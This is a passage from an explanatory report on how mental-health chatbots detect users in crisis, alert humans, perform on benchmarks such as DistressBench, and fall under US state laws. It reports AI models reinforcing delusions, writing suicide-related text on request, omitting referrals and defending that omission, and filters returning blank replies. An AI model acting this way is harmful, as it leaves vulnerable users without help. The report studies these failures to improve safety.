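Response times fell sharply. On a typical day in October, specialists saw half the flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes. They usually reacted within a minute of the Slack post, so nearly all of the remaining delay came from the program and its ten-minute schedule.

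The comparison with nine hours somewhat overstates the system's improvement, because nine hours is an average, which a few very slow replies can inflate, while the system's figure is a median. The measured time also ended when a specialist pressed the button, possibly some time before anyone spoke to the patient. Swaminathan and colleagues leave the effect on patients' health to future research.

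Cerebral's patients already had a care team and had agreed in writing to receive care. The company knew who they were and what treatment they were having, so a specialist who saw a flag could open the patient's record. A support bot with anonymous users could run the same software and still have nobody to alert and no way to reach the user.

### What later systems have done

Later projects have mostly put the alert inside a chatbot and tested it on fewer people. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave 125 US adults a generative chatbot from Spring Health, the researchers' employer, for two weeks. Its detector looked for self-harm, harm to others and harm from others. It raised ten alerts. A clinician read each transcript within two hours, and none justified a phone call. Some of the self-harm alerts came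 from users who mentioned death while describing a panic attack or worrying about a loved one.

The pilot excluded anyone who had reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, so it tested whether alerts reach a clinician but not whether the arrangement helps someone in danger. Two hours would be a long wait for such a person. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of group therapy with a chatbot, reports that therapists could follow the conversations and that no alert went off.

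#### Staff who read everything

The Therabot trial had much heavier supervision. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team read every message and got a page whenever a risk classifier raised an alert, and that staff then contacted the participant. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* records 15 interventions over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

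Staff checked Therabot's replies only after it had sent them, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, so bad medical advice went uncorrected until someone contacted the participant. A rule-based bot with approved lines should need few such corrections. It would still need people to handle safety concerns like the 15 raised with Therabot, because those came from what users wrote.

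#### A lock that only a clinician can open

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking avatar for use under a therapist's supervision. An LLM checks each statement for danger. If it detects suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the system ends the conversation and shows hotline numbers, and the user cannot return until a clinician has reviewed the case. If it detects signs of delusions, hallucinations or mania, the avatar says that talking to an AI may not be helpful right now, but the user can continue.

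The lock guarantees that a human looks at the case before the software replies to the user again, but the user can't use the software until that happens. If a message triggers the lock on a Friday night and the clinic reopens on Monday, the user loses a source of support for the whole weekend, perhaps because of a figure of speech. With a detector like the one in the earlier example, nearly all lockouts would be mistakes.

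The safety check takes about two seconds on average and runs while the avatar prepares its answer. The avatar starts speaking almost as soon as the first words are ready, so it might begin to answer a disclosure before the lock takes effect.

Kamber and colleagues have not yet evaluated the safety system. They tested the quality of single replies, which 11 mental health professionals rated above human therapists' replies. A lock may suit a clinic with someone on duty to open it, but a service without staff should not have one.

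### How often anyone is watching

Arrangements like these are unusual. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of generative chatbots for mental health. It names seven in which a human had some continuing role, and most of the others reported no human monitoring during use.

Even among the seven, the human role varied widely. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, while moderators reviewed flagged content from Clare and Emohaa. In the ComPeer study, researchers only stayed in contact with participants. Only two of the 21 studies had a formal process for recording harm, so nobody can tell how many crises went unnoticed in the rest.

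Another review, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, appears to contradict this. It counts 18 studies with some human support and only eight with fully autonomous chatbots, but its definition of support includes a teacher supervising a class, who may not know what the students are typing.

### How much work it takes

Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone can read every message outside a trial, and suggest using classifiers to pick out cases for human review. Even then, the example detector raises about 2,100 flags per 100,000 messages. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 175 hours, which is more than four weeks of full-time work for one person. If each of the 95 real crises then needs a half-hour call, that adds about 48 hours.

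| Who or what the staff review, per 100,000 messages | Items | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 100,000 | 10 seconds | 278 hours |
| Every flag from the example detector | 2,100 | 5 minutes | 175 hours |
| Flags at about Cerebral's rate | 800 | 5 minutes | 67 hours |
| Only users who answer "yes" to a direct question after a flag | 126 | 5 minutes | 10.5 hours |

A mediocre detector thus saves surprisingly little work compared with skimming everything. Asking the user directly saves far more. The 126 in the last row are the users who would say "yes" in the earlier example, of whom 86 are in crisis and 40 are not. But staff never hear about the nine or so users who are in crisis and deny it.

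The totals also hide the problem of timing. If the 100,000 messages arrive over 30 days, there are on average 2.9 flags an hour, and a reviewer who needs five minutes for each can handle 12. For flags that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait before review starts is

W = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of flags arriving per hour and μ the number that one reviewer can handle. At the average rate, the wait is under two minutes. If three times as many flags arrive in the evening, it rises to about 13 minutes. At four times the average rate, it approaches three hours if the rush lasts long enough. A service that plans for its average hour will be slowest when it is busiest.

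The service also needs someone on duty at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and in practice at least five once they take holidays, even if they see only one flag a night. For a small service, the cost of this cover will usually matter more than the five minutes spent on each flag.

### What a service without staff can offer

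A free bot maintained by two volunteers cannot provide a person to step in, and it should say so before the first conversation and again after a message is flagged. A short notice is enough, with the contacts listed underneath: "This is an automated program. Nobody reads what you write here. If you want to talk to a person, these services can help."

A vague reassurance such as "We've let our team know" changes what people do next, even though it sounds kinder. To use invented numbers, suppose that 30 of 100 users in danger would contact a crisis line if they knew nobody was monitoring the chat, but only 10 would if they thought help was coming. If no help comes, 20 fewer people have contacted a crisis line because of the promise. Users who wait for help that never arrives may also feel surer that nobody cares. For a service with no staff, the promise has no benefit that could offset this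 harm.

Services with part-time cover can be just as precise: "A clinician reads flagged messages on weekdays from 9 to 5. Nobody will see this before Monday." They should not collect an emergency contact unless somebody will use it.

The bot can also draft a text for the user to send, such as "I'm having a bad night. Can you ring me?" This involves a friend without requiring staff or stored phone numbers, and the user decides whom to tell. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, which is about young people, asks for one-tap cards that lead to parents, counsellors and crisis services, coping plans that users can print, and a caring message 24 to 72 hours later. A small bot could do all of this. It should send the later message only to users who have asked for one, and label it as automatic.

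### What the large AI companies do now

OpenAI has gone furthest in alerting other people when a user may be in danger. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to talk to them first. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

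Parents who link their account to a teenager's can already receive alerts about signs of acute distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also describes sending human reviewers conversations in which users plan to harm others.

Trusted Contact has gaps. OpenAI warns that the contact may not be able to respond straight away, and there is no second contact to try. Wilcox points out that a user can open another account, and that a friend who declines the invitation may add to the user's distress.

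Few people may know about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer set up a new account in September and saw no mention of it. When she asked the voice version about it, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts. Some of those users will already be too distressed to set it up.

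Anthropic relies on referring users to outside help. A separate classifier scans conversations with Claude, and a banner offers helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of them, along with a safety plan from Koko. The banner then does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic sends no conversations to either organisation. Its published protocol includes no named contact and no alert to parents, and its consumer app is for adults only. Staff do have procedures for assessing concerns from outside, such as a report from another user.

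Google announced in 2026 that Gemini would direct users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a possible crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, told Hepburn that it works with ThroughLine and Koko, but she needed several clicks to reach the resources when she tried it. These are also referrals, so the user has to act on them to get help.

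### Acting without the user's consent

People disagree most about users who are in danger and don't want anyone told. Those who favour acting anyway can point to Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old whose death NPR reported in August 2026. She died in February 2025, after months of using ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry, in conversations that fill nearly 1,800 pages.

Laura Reiley's daughter had moved in with her parents and was seeing a human therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. ChatGPT told her to seek professional help and gave her the number 988, but it is unclear whether she used it. Several people close to her could have acted on a single message. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in those relationships.

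An alert feature that users must switch on may miss people who are seriously considering suicide. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that such people believe they are a burden to others. They are unlikely to name a friend to be alerted. Doctors have a duty to intervene when a patient is at immediate risk, and supporters of alerts can reasonably ask why software that acts as a therapist should have no such duty.

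The argument against having chatbots bring in a human also draws on Sophie Rottenberg's death. Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* quotes her mother, Reiley, who wrote that a human therapist might have had Sophie committed to hospital, and that Sophie may have kept quiet in therapy because she feared this. Talking to a robot "had fewer consequences", Reiley wrote. If the chatbot could also have led to her being committed, Sophie might have told no one at all.

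Fear of such consequences is common. Many reluctant users in the Koko trial did not want the police called, and a police visit can do harm. An alert also discloses private information, which nobody can take back. The person who receives the alert may be the one the user is afraid of, or a parent who will punish a teenager for what it reveals. The alert may also be wrong. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* notes that any assessment has little power to predict who will harm themselves.

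Much of the dispute turns on how many people would stop confiding in a bot that can tell others. Let *b* be the chance that a disclosure leads to help when the bot only refers, *a* the chance when it can also alert someone, and *k* the share of users who would still disclose if they knew about the alerts. Alerts bring help to more people when

ka > b, or equivalently k > b/a

If referral works 20% of the time and alerts work 50% of the time, alerts work better overall when more than 40% of users keep talking. Nobody has measured this share, *k*, and the formula leaves out the harm from false alarms. Supporters of each approach can sincerely disagree because they guess different values for *k*.

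Asking users for consent in advance avoids much of the conflict. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had lived through suicidal thoughts or attempts. The participants wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. A support bot with staff should therefore offer to let users choose a contact in the first calm conversation, explain exactly what the contact would see, and warn the user before sending anything.

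If a user has refused, only a trained person should decide to go further, and only on strong evidence. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* describes a proposal for chatbot users who plan violence. Humans would review each case and refer it to the authorities only if the threat was credible, specific and imminent. The same standard is reasonable for suicide. The reviewer should try to reach the user first, as crisis lines generally do, and ask for a mental health team instead of the police wherever one is available.

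## How chatbots perform when tested with users in crisis

Leaving people in crisis alone with a chatbot to test it would be unethical, so researchers pose as users or simulate them with software. Most of the newest tests involve LLM-based chatbots, but scripted ones can make many of the same mistakes.

### Apps made for support

Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 chatbots the same series of messages, which drew on the Columbia questions and expressed increasing suicidal risk. Twenty-four of the bots were meant for mental health care and five were general-purpose AI models, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). None responded adequately by the study's criteria. Fifteen met a looser standard, but the other 14 did not. Many left out emergency contacts, which developers can add without improving language recognition.

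Elbarbary and colleagues' review covers this test and an analysis of nine commercial bots. The bots led users through structured exercises well, but none responded adequately to a high-risk crisis.

An app can fail a user as badly through its layout as through its replies. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026) had three psychologists score six apps on the help that a person in crisis could find and use. The psychologists sent each app plainly worded crisis messages and looked through its menus. An app could earn up to 24 points for covering several kinds of crisis and support, 13 for hotlines and emergency services, 12 for how easily users could reach help, and 16 for clear wording, local information, access for disabled users, and telling users about the crisis features in advance.

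The average score was 24.9 out of 65. Wysa scored highest, at 40.3, and the lowest score was 13.0. Some apps hid their crisis contacts behind the conversation, and several gave users broken links to outside websites. The three psychologists' scores agreed closely, but two of them had designed the framework, and one of those two works for Elomia Health, which makes its own chatbot. The test did not measure false alarms, so an app that treated every mention of stress as a crisis would have lost no points.

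Wysa came first, but such a score leaves out a lot. A few months later, Common Sense Media rated Wysa's overall risk "Unacceptable" because of what the chatbot had written to teenagers' test accounts.

Many young people use bots that weren't designed for therapy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025) tested Replika, Snapchat's My AI, and popular "therapist" or "psychologist" characters on PolyBuzz, Character.AI and CHAI. Raters played either a high school student with social anxiety or a college student with depression, and adapted their messages to the bot's replies. They held 20 conversations and marked each bot on a list of yes-or-no items. The bots passed 89% of the items on avoiding harm and misinformation, but only 39% of those on monitoring users and responding to risk. The conversations date from 2024, so the bots may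 have changed since.

### General-purpose models

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. The messages expressed suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance problems or dangerous risk-taking. Each model saw one message at a time, with no earlier conversation, and replied to it three times. An LLM then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using instructions from a team that included psychologists.

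GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five handled indirect signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

The study also shows that recognising a crisis and responding well to it are separate skills. Three of the models sorted messages by type of crisis. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts more than GPT-5 nano did, but it wrote more harmful replies. Developers of hybrid bots should therefore test the detector and the replies separately, even if the same model does both jobs.

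The clearest evidence of improvement comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024 and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours, such as helping users to reach human support, which Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

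Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Transluce also compared the companies' consumer apps with the versions they sell to developers. The apps show banners with crisis contacts but were not generally safer otherwise. A developer who builds a hybrid bot on one of these models probably gets much the same replies as the app's users but no banner, and so has to add the contacts.

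### Crises that the bot misses

Chatbots still miss many crises that users only hint at. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, a test of six leading models in 300 role-played conversations of 10 to 15 turns. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but did worse when signs were subtle or built up slowly. According to GeekWire, they often noticed distress but didn't respond in a way a clinician would consider adequate. Mpathic, the company behind mPACT, sells safety testing to AI companies, so it benefits when tests find problems. Its results are compatible with Transluce's, since a model can be much better than its predecessors and still fall short of a clinician's standard.

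A user in crisis may also make what looks like a practical request. Transluce's simulated users sometimes asked for a farewell note or a story about suicide when the rest of the conversation suggested that they were writing about themselves. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that" and still help with the task. A scripted bot won't write the note, but it might treat the request as unrecognized and offer a list of emotions.

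Some failures come from safety software itself. In a test by Scale AI, one model returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A test that checks only for harmful text would not count these blank replies as failures.

### Noticing without referring

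That test is DistressBench, the most detailed so far. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations, which range from acute distress to planning an attempt and its aftermath. For each conversation, a clinician settled a list of things that a good reply should do and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. Three LLM judges decided by majority whether a reply did each one. The score is

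S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i* and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. If the weights are 20, 15, 10 and 5 and a reply meets the first and third criteria, it scores 30/50, or 60%.

The best of the 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. The clinicians' own model answers scored 98.7%, although they had the criteria in front of them and the AI models did not. Scores differed greatly by type of criterion:

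| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models are good at avoiding what they should not write but worse at taking the steps a clinician would take. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for giving resources.

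A reply could fail the referral criteria even if it referred the user to help, for example by naming a general crisis line when the clinician wanted a specialised one. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, with 77% naming a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route at all. Applying that 5.5% to the 35.3% of recognised crises that failed the criteria gives about 2% of recognised crises in which the user got no referral anywhere in the conversation.

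Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company or role play, do much worse than general assistants. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* reports a test in which general assistants recognised the need for professional help in 90% of their responses and referred the user to a specific resource in 73.3%. For companion bots, the figures were 40% and 11.1%. If bots referred users only after recognising the need, general assistants gave a referral in about 81% of the responses that recognised it, and companion bots in about 28%.

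Models may omit referrals because they rate replies without them more highly. Rein and colleagues showed pairs of replies to 22 of the models. One reply in each pair met a criterion that the model's own reply had missed. The models could usually tell which reply met the criterion when they were shown it, but otherwise they tended to prefer the other reply. Where the criterion concerned resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations defended leaving the resources out. A hybrid bot should therefore add the contacts by rule instead of letting the LLM decide whether the user needs them.

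### Poor referrals

A chatbot can also give a user a poor referral. In the 9,000-answer test that Elbarbary and colleagues review, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The old US number still connects to 988, so the mistake was less serious than giving a number that no longer works or belongs to another country.

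*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, an earlier study by Sobowale's group, tested therapy bots in OpenAI's GPT Store. All of them advised a user with passive suicidal thoughts to connect with someone, but often gave the hotline number only when the tester asked how to do that. One bot showed advertising based on what the user had written. An offer to upgrade to a paid plan would be just as inappropriate at that moment, and might make the user think that help costs money.

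In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the DistressBench sample, the bot told the user early on how to get help but had stopped mentioning it by the last reply. A scripted bot can avoid this by keeping the contact details fixed on the screen.

Axios reports that newer models may urge users to seek support and then still provide the suicide-related writing they asked for. A test that checks only for a hotline number would pass such a reply.

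Tests give little weight to other faults. Location and language together are worth only 4 of the 65 points in Knysh and Pohrebniak's framework. DistressBench assumes the user is in the United States, so a bot that recommends 988 to everyone could score well. It also scores only the final reply, so a bot gets no credit for checking later whether the user got through.

### Whether scripts do better

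None of these tests reports separate results for scripted and LLM-based bots. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that careful clinical design matters more than the underlying technology. Their main example of a well-designed bot is a version of GPT-4 that follows an established model of crisis intervention. One promising system is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The gap between assistants and companions is better evidence for it, because most bots of both kinds run on LLMs.

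When a user states the danger openly, a scripted bot with a good word list and correct contacts should do at least as well as an average LLM, because it can show the same approved reply, including the phone number, every time. An LLM has the advantage when a user only hints at danger, though current models often miss hints too. A mistake in a scripted bot's rules affects every user who reaches that branch, but one test of the branch is enough to find it.

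### How far to trust the scores

#### Users who do not react

In DistressBench, clinicians fixed the user's messages in advance. The user's second message is the same whether the bot answers the first one warmly or coldly, so the test cannot detect a bot that makes people stop talking. VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having an LLM play the user and answer whatever the bot writes. Clinicians who reviewed an earlier version had mixed opinions of how realistic these simulated users were.

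Most conversations in these tests are also short. In DistressBench, models scored lower on longer conversations than on single messages (68.5% against 74.2%), though nearly all the longer ones had only three messages from the user. Rein and colleagues could not determine whether length caused the difference. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots missed signs of a crisis that teenagers scattered through a conversation. According to the same report, as quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, chatbots replied suitably in brief exchanges but did dramatically worse in longer ones.

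Harm can also build up without any one reply looking dangerous. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a test of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations with users who had conditions such as depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the test, the bots could reinforce these users' harmful patterns of thought. A scripted bot could do something similar by offering an anxious person reassurance every night.

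#### Judges who disagree

Researchers measure how far two judges agree with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is how often the two clinicians agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when nearly every reply fails. If two clinicians each pass 5% of replies at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time, so actual agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26.

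In the DistressBench study, agreement between pairs of clinicians was 0.64 overall but only 0.27 on disclaimers. Their raw percentage agreement was lowest on whether a reply had recognised the crisis, because some expected the bot to name the user's distress and others accepted a reply that only responded to it. When clinicians tried to judge the safety of every turn in a conversation, their agreement was close to chance (0.03), and Rein and colleagues withdrew that analysis.

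The panel of three LLM judges agreed with individual clinicians better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.73), partly because a majority vote evens out individual errors. One of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, was also the lowest-scoring model in the test and met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising a crisis. However, a panel of three different judges ranked the 25 models almost identically. A more serious problem is that both panels applied the same criteria, and Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that a high score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply.

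#### Points for length and hotline numbers

Longer replies have more chances to meet each item on the test's checklist. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may overcorrect, because naming a crisis line or giving a safety plan takes words, but few people in acute distress will read a reply that long. A scripted bot that thanks the user, asks one question and shows two buttons would probably score poorly on this test but might still help the user more than a long reply would.

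Scores also depend on which criteria are on the list. The software that drafted the lists for DistressBench included a criterion for a safety disclaimer in every conversation, which lowers the score of nearly every model. Chatbots earn points for giving a hotline number whether or not the user would call it. In the Dutch trial of referral texts, about two thirds of the people who finished chose "exit" over "helpline", and none of these tests would have detected which one they chose.

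#### Models that have moved on

Results go out of date quickly. Some studies in Elbarbary and colleagues' review tested GPT-3.5, and Transluce's comparison shows how much models have changed even since GPT-4o. Old results, whether good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about a current model. For example, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9% on DistressBench, slightly below version 1.2. Developers should therefore rerun their tests whenever the model behind a hybrid bot changes.

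Most tests also focus on emergencies, as OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out. OpenAI worked with more than 80 mental health experts to build a benchmark that covers ordinary conversations too. These conversations are closer to a support bot's daily work, since most of its users are worried or sad but not in danger.

### Why no test shows an effect on users

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot's reply follows clinical advice, but not whether it changes what a person does next, such as calling a helpline, or whether that person recovers or dies. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict real-world harm.

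The studies with real people come only a little closer to testing chatbots with users in crisis. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which about 30 (3%) reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group. They also describe a small randomised trial of a chatbot for suicidal patients in emergency departments. The chatbot improved the care that patients received, but these patients already had hospital staff around them.

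A trial that measured suicide attempts would have to be enormous, because attempts are rare even among people at risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. Suppose that 1% of a bot's users attempt suicide within six months and that better replies would prevent a fifth of these attempts, bringing the rate down to 0.8%. Each group would then need about 35,000 people, and the researchers would have to find out what happened to all of them. An anonymous bot that stores only a first name cannot do that. Nor could researchers ethically give one group a bot that ignores crises, so they would have to compare two acceptable designs, and the difference between those is likely to be smaller still.

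### Testing every branch of a scripted bot

A scripted bot has one great advantage here. Its developer can list every state of the conversation and test each of them before release.

Testing every possible conversation is out of the question. In a flow with 12 states and 10 kinds of message, there are 10¹² sequences of 12 messages. Sending each kind of message once in each state takes only 120 tests, and a program can run them after every change. The 10 kinds could be:

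- an expected answer;
- a refusal;
- random letters;
- a blank message;
- a message in another language;
- a request for a human;
- an open statement of suicidal thoughts;
- a hint at them;
- a disclosure of abuse;
- symptoms of a medical emergency.

These single-step tests miss faults that depend on what happened earlier, such as a counter that never reaches its limit. The branches where that is likely need scripts of their own:

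| Branch | What the tester does | The bot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Sends two messages in a row that fit nothing | It asks for other words once, offers a list, then goes on without a label |
| Nothing on the list fits | Chooses "none of these", then repeats the test with "I don't know" | The two replies differ, and neither assigns an emotion |
| All refused | Declines each exercise until none is left | No declined exercise returns, no menu is blank, and human help appears |
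| No exercise wanted | Chooses "No exercise today" at the first offer | It offers no further exercise |
| Exercise made things worse | Reports "much worse" during the exercise and after it | It stops, checks for a crisis and offers a person |
| Crisis in an unexpected place | Discloses danger in the box for a first name | The next reply responds to the danger |
| Detector out of order | Switches off the crisis check | It shows crisis contacts and does not treat the user as safe |
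| Country unknown | Declines to give a location | It links to an international directory |

The 2021 SAT bot asks its seven questions in random order and fills short lists with random exercises, so a fault may appear in one run and vanish in the next. The developer should add a test mode that fixes the order. A program can quickly go through all 5,040 possible orders of the seven questions.

A fixed rule needs to be tested only once on each input, because the same input always produces the same output. A classifier needs to be tested on hundreds of different wordings, including misspelt ones and harmless ones that sound alarming. An LLM needs both varied wordings and repeated runs, because its reply to the same message can vary. Rein and colleagues ran each model three times, and the 9,000-answer test repeated each question 100 times.

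Clinicians and people who have lived through a crisis should write the test messages, in every language the bot accepts. The developer should keep half the messages away from whoever writes the rules. Otherwise the rule writers may add each failed phrase to the word list until the bot passes, as Woebot's maker did with the BBC's phrases. Rein and colleagues hold back 359 of their 718 conversations to guard against a similar problem.

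A person also has to test the buttons on a real phone, because an automated test can confirm that a number appears on the screen but would miss a link that opens an empty page or a helpline that closes at ten.

### What to watch after release

Real users will write things that no tester thought of. A small service can learn a good deal from counts alone, without keeping anyone's words:

- the share of messages that end in a no match, for each step and language;
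- the share of users who decline every exercise, and how many of them then open the contacts or leave;
- flags per 1,000 conversations, for each type of danger;
- the share of flagged users who tell the bot it has misunderstood them;
- the share of flagged users who open a contact, carry on or close the app;
- links and numbers that fail a weekly check;
- for a service with staff, the time until someone opens an alert.

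The developer also needs to know how much these figures vary by chance. If 8% of messages normally end in a no match, the standard error for a week with 1,000 messages is √(0.08 × 0.92/1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. A week at 9% could easily be chance, but 11% is more than three standard errors above normal, so someone should look for a cause, such as a broken update or a new group of users. A sudden fall in crisis flags is just as worrying as a rise, because the detector may have stopped working.

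The number of taps on the crisis contacts is a poor target. A developer could raise it by displaying the contacts in a way that causes accidental taps, and the count doesn't measure whether anybody answered.

Counts of flagged conversations leave out the crises that the detector missed. To estimate how many it missed, clinicians have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations from users who have agreed to this. Suppose a bot has 10,000 unflagged conversations in a month, and clinicians read 500 and find one missed crisis. The best estimate is 20 missed crises that month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 110. If the detector caught 40 crises, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 98%. A small service would have to combine many months of samples to get a useful figure.

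Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested an LLM that reviews whole conversations between users and AI therapists. On 100 conversations that clinicians had written for the test, it caught every one in which the user showed signs of self-harm, but only 74% of those in which the AI therapist encouraged such thoughts or responded badly to them. Because the samples were small, the true rates could be as low as 84% and 54%, respectively.

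The weaker result matters less for a scripted bot, because its developer knows every reply it can give. A few lines of code can check whether each flag led to the approved reply and whether the contacts appeared, and alert the developer the first time either check fails.

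## What laws and health regulators require

Several US states now require some safeguards that a careful developer would include anyway, such as showing crisis contacts when a user mentions suicide. Which laws apply to a particular bot depends on how they define what they cover. Companion laws cover chatbots that behave like a friend, therapy laws reserve treatment for licensed people, and medical device rules cover products meant to treat a condition. A scripted bot that only recommends exercises can fall under all of these or none, depending on details such as whether it remembers its users.

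### The first companion laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Operators (the companions' providers) must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must give this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but the opening notice is required only once a day.

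Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a companion must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and must refer those users to a crisis service such as 988. Operators do not have to report anything to the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Users cannot sue under the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

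California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, or if they know that the user is a minor. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and operators must publish its details on their website.

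From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they issued, without including any information about users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A scripted bot can meet these duties for adult users with little effort. It needs a detector, an approved reply with working contacts, a notice that the bot is a program, a page describing the protocol, and a counter.

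### The laws of 2026

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026), and Hawaii soon became the twelfth. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that all the laws it surveyed require a protocol for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders.

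Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Users can sue in both states. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) puts the damages in Oregon at $1,000 per violation.

#### Children in California

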